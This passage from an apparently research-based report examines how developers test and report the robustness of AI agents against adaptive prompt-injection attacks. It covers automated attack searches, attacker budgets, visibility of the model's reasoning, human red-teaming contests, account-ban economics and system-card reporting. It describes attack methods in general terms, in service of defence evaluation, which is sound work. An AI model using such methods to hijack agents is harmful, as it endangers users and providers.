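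The simplest check for a weak attack is to run it without the defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on IPI Arena even without a defence, so withstanding it there would not be evidence that a defence is robust. Damianakis and Psounis broke 16 of the 41 scenarios by combining two of AutoPI's search strategies.

It also helps to know whether the agent can carry out the attacker's task. Damianakis and Psounis gave the model each injected task 50 times, as though the user had asked for it. The share of tasks it completed at least once is a rough ceiling for the ASR. If a model can complete only half of the tasks when asked openly, an ASR of 45% is close to the maximum.

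An attacker that beats an easy target may still fail against a harder one. The three Flash models that failed against Gemini 4 Argon had broken between 83% and 89% of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a developer could reasonably have concluded from those results that they were competent attackers. Developers therefore have reason to include the strongest attacking model available, even if weaker ones beat the easier target.

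The developer should then raise the budget until more attempts stop helping. Kurakin and colleagues' attack on Gemini 4 Argon hadn't reached that point when they stopped at 320 queries.

A report that gives only the number of attempts leaves out part of the attacker's budget, including computation and prior training. PIMiner used as much computation for 32 attempts per scenario as AutoPI used for 529. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo's scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the standard attack, because it had already trained against other models. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that this training would take at least 78 GPU-hours on their hardware.

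The result of a robustness test also depends on what the attacker can see. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 92% of scenarios when the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could read its reasoning, and 100% when it could not. If a product shows its reasoning to users, the developer should test it with the reasoning visible to the attacker.

Repeating the search with several random seeds helps because a trained attacker may settle on a different strategy each time. The developer should count a scenario as broken if any run breaks it. In the IPI Arena test, AutoPI's two strategies broke 14 and 11 scenarios separately but 16 between them, so averaging the two would have undercounted the broken scenarios.

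People may find attacks that none of these programs find. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, although static tests of these defences had given attack success rates as low as 1%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human red-teaming may now be close to saturation against the best models, but their evidence comes from replaying saved attacks, so it doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could adapt their attacks again.

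If a capable attacker passes these checks and still fails, the developer has useful evidence that the defence is hard to break. The evidence is stronger when independent teams using different methods also fail, since they are less likely to have all missed the same weakness.

### The strongest attacker or the cost of an attack

Researchers disagree about how strong a defence has to be before a developer can call it robust. Nasr and colleagues say they are studying whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence robust if any adaptive version of their attack loop defeats it. They give the attacker ample computing power and argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. They make an exception for defences that, like good encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can supply.

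Others are satisfied if a defence makes attacks hard enough. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google designed its layered protections for Gemini to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex. SecurityWeek describes this as the realistic purpose of such work and reports that one adaptive attack's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 would still fail Nasr and colleagues' standard, but an attacker would have to work harder or accept more failures.

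The argument from cost is strongest when the provider can detect failed attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the provider detects each failed one with probability d and bans the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

If p is 1% and d is 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. Detection makes a large difference, because an attacker who could retry forever would eventually succeed. But an attacker with ten accounts would succeed with at least one 62% of the time. If the provider detects only 1% of failed attempts, even a single account gives a 50% chance. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, which favours the defender.

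Banning accounts is better suited to stopping jailbreaks than injections, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may not have an account with the provider, although they would normally need one to practise against the provider's agent.

Damianakis and Psounis take a middle position. They give their attacker full knowledge of the user's task and hundreds of attempts, but acknowledge that real attackers rarely know so much and risk exposure with every failure. The attack success rates they report therefore don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, and they aren't upper limits either, because an attacker could use methods that AutoPI doesn't try.

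Both standards have a legitimate use, but they support different claims. Nasr and colleagues' standard is better for an agent that can move large sums of money, or for any defence that attackers can download. For a hosted chatbot where each failure does little harm, making an attack take ten times as much effort may be worthwhile. A developer who relies on this extra effort should report how many attempts a good adaptive attacker needs, how many the provider detects and how easily the attacker can get another account. A low ASR against static attacks doesn't measure any of these.

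### How developers report their results

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, have begun to reflect these problems. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning in the Claude Opus 5.5 card that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". They report that Anthropic and Google both still replay a fixed set of attacks from a public contest, and that both state how many attempts their adaptive results are based on. Using both kinds of test is reasonable, since a fixed set makes it easy to compare models, as long as the card doesn't present the replay results as evidence about robustness to adaptive attackers.

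Comparisons between models can be easier to support than absolute claims. In *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". This could be true even if attacks on Gemini 2.5 often succeeded, but to support it the company would have to test the old and new models in the same way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the white paper behind the announcement, describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions. The attacks need to adapt afresh to each version, because replaying those that beat the old model would favour the new one.

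A comparison of models can also depend on how long the attacker may talk to them. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested commercial models for Cisco with single messages and with longer conversations. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a developer who claims to have the safer model should say which kind of attack the ranking is based on.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that developers report coverage and results for each class of attack alongside the adaptive attack success rate. Readers also need to know the system's utility on benign inputs and the number of trials.

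The results that He and colleagues report for PIPETTE on GPT-OSS-20B show what difference this makes. A reader could easily infer the first claim below from their headline figures, though they don't make it themselves.

**Overstated:** PIPETTE makes GPT-OSS-20B robust to adaptive prompt injection at almost no cost to its usefulness.

A developer can claim that PIPETTE's training made GPT-OSS-20B harder for two automated searches to hijack on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The tasks were selected because static attacks had succeeded on them against another model. A genetic search hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 37 tasks before training and 4 afterwards (10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 24%), and a second search, TAP, went from 20 tasks to 2. Both used a 4-billion-parameter attacker with about 250 attempts per task and no instructions about the defence. Nobody measured how many attack strategies the searches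 covered, and no human attackers took part. The model completed 49 of 97 ordinary tasks before training and 48 afterwards, but this test was too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points. The results don't show how the model would do against stronger attackers, with other tools or on a representative sample of tasks.
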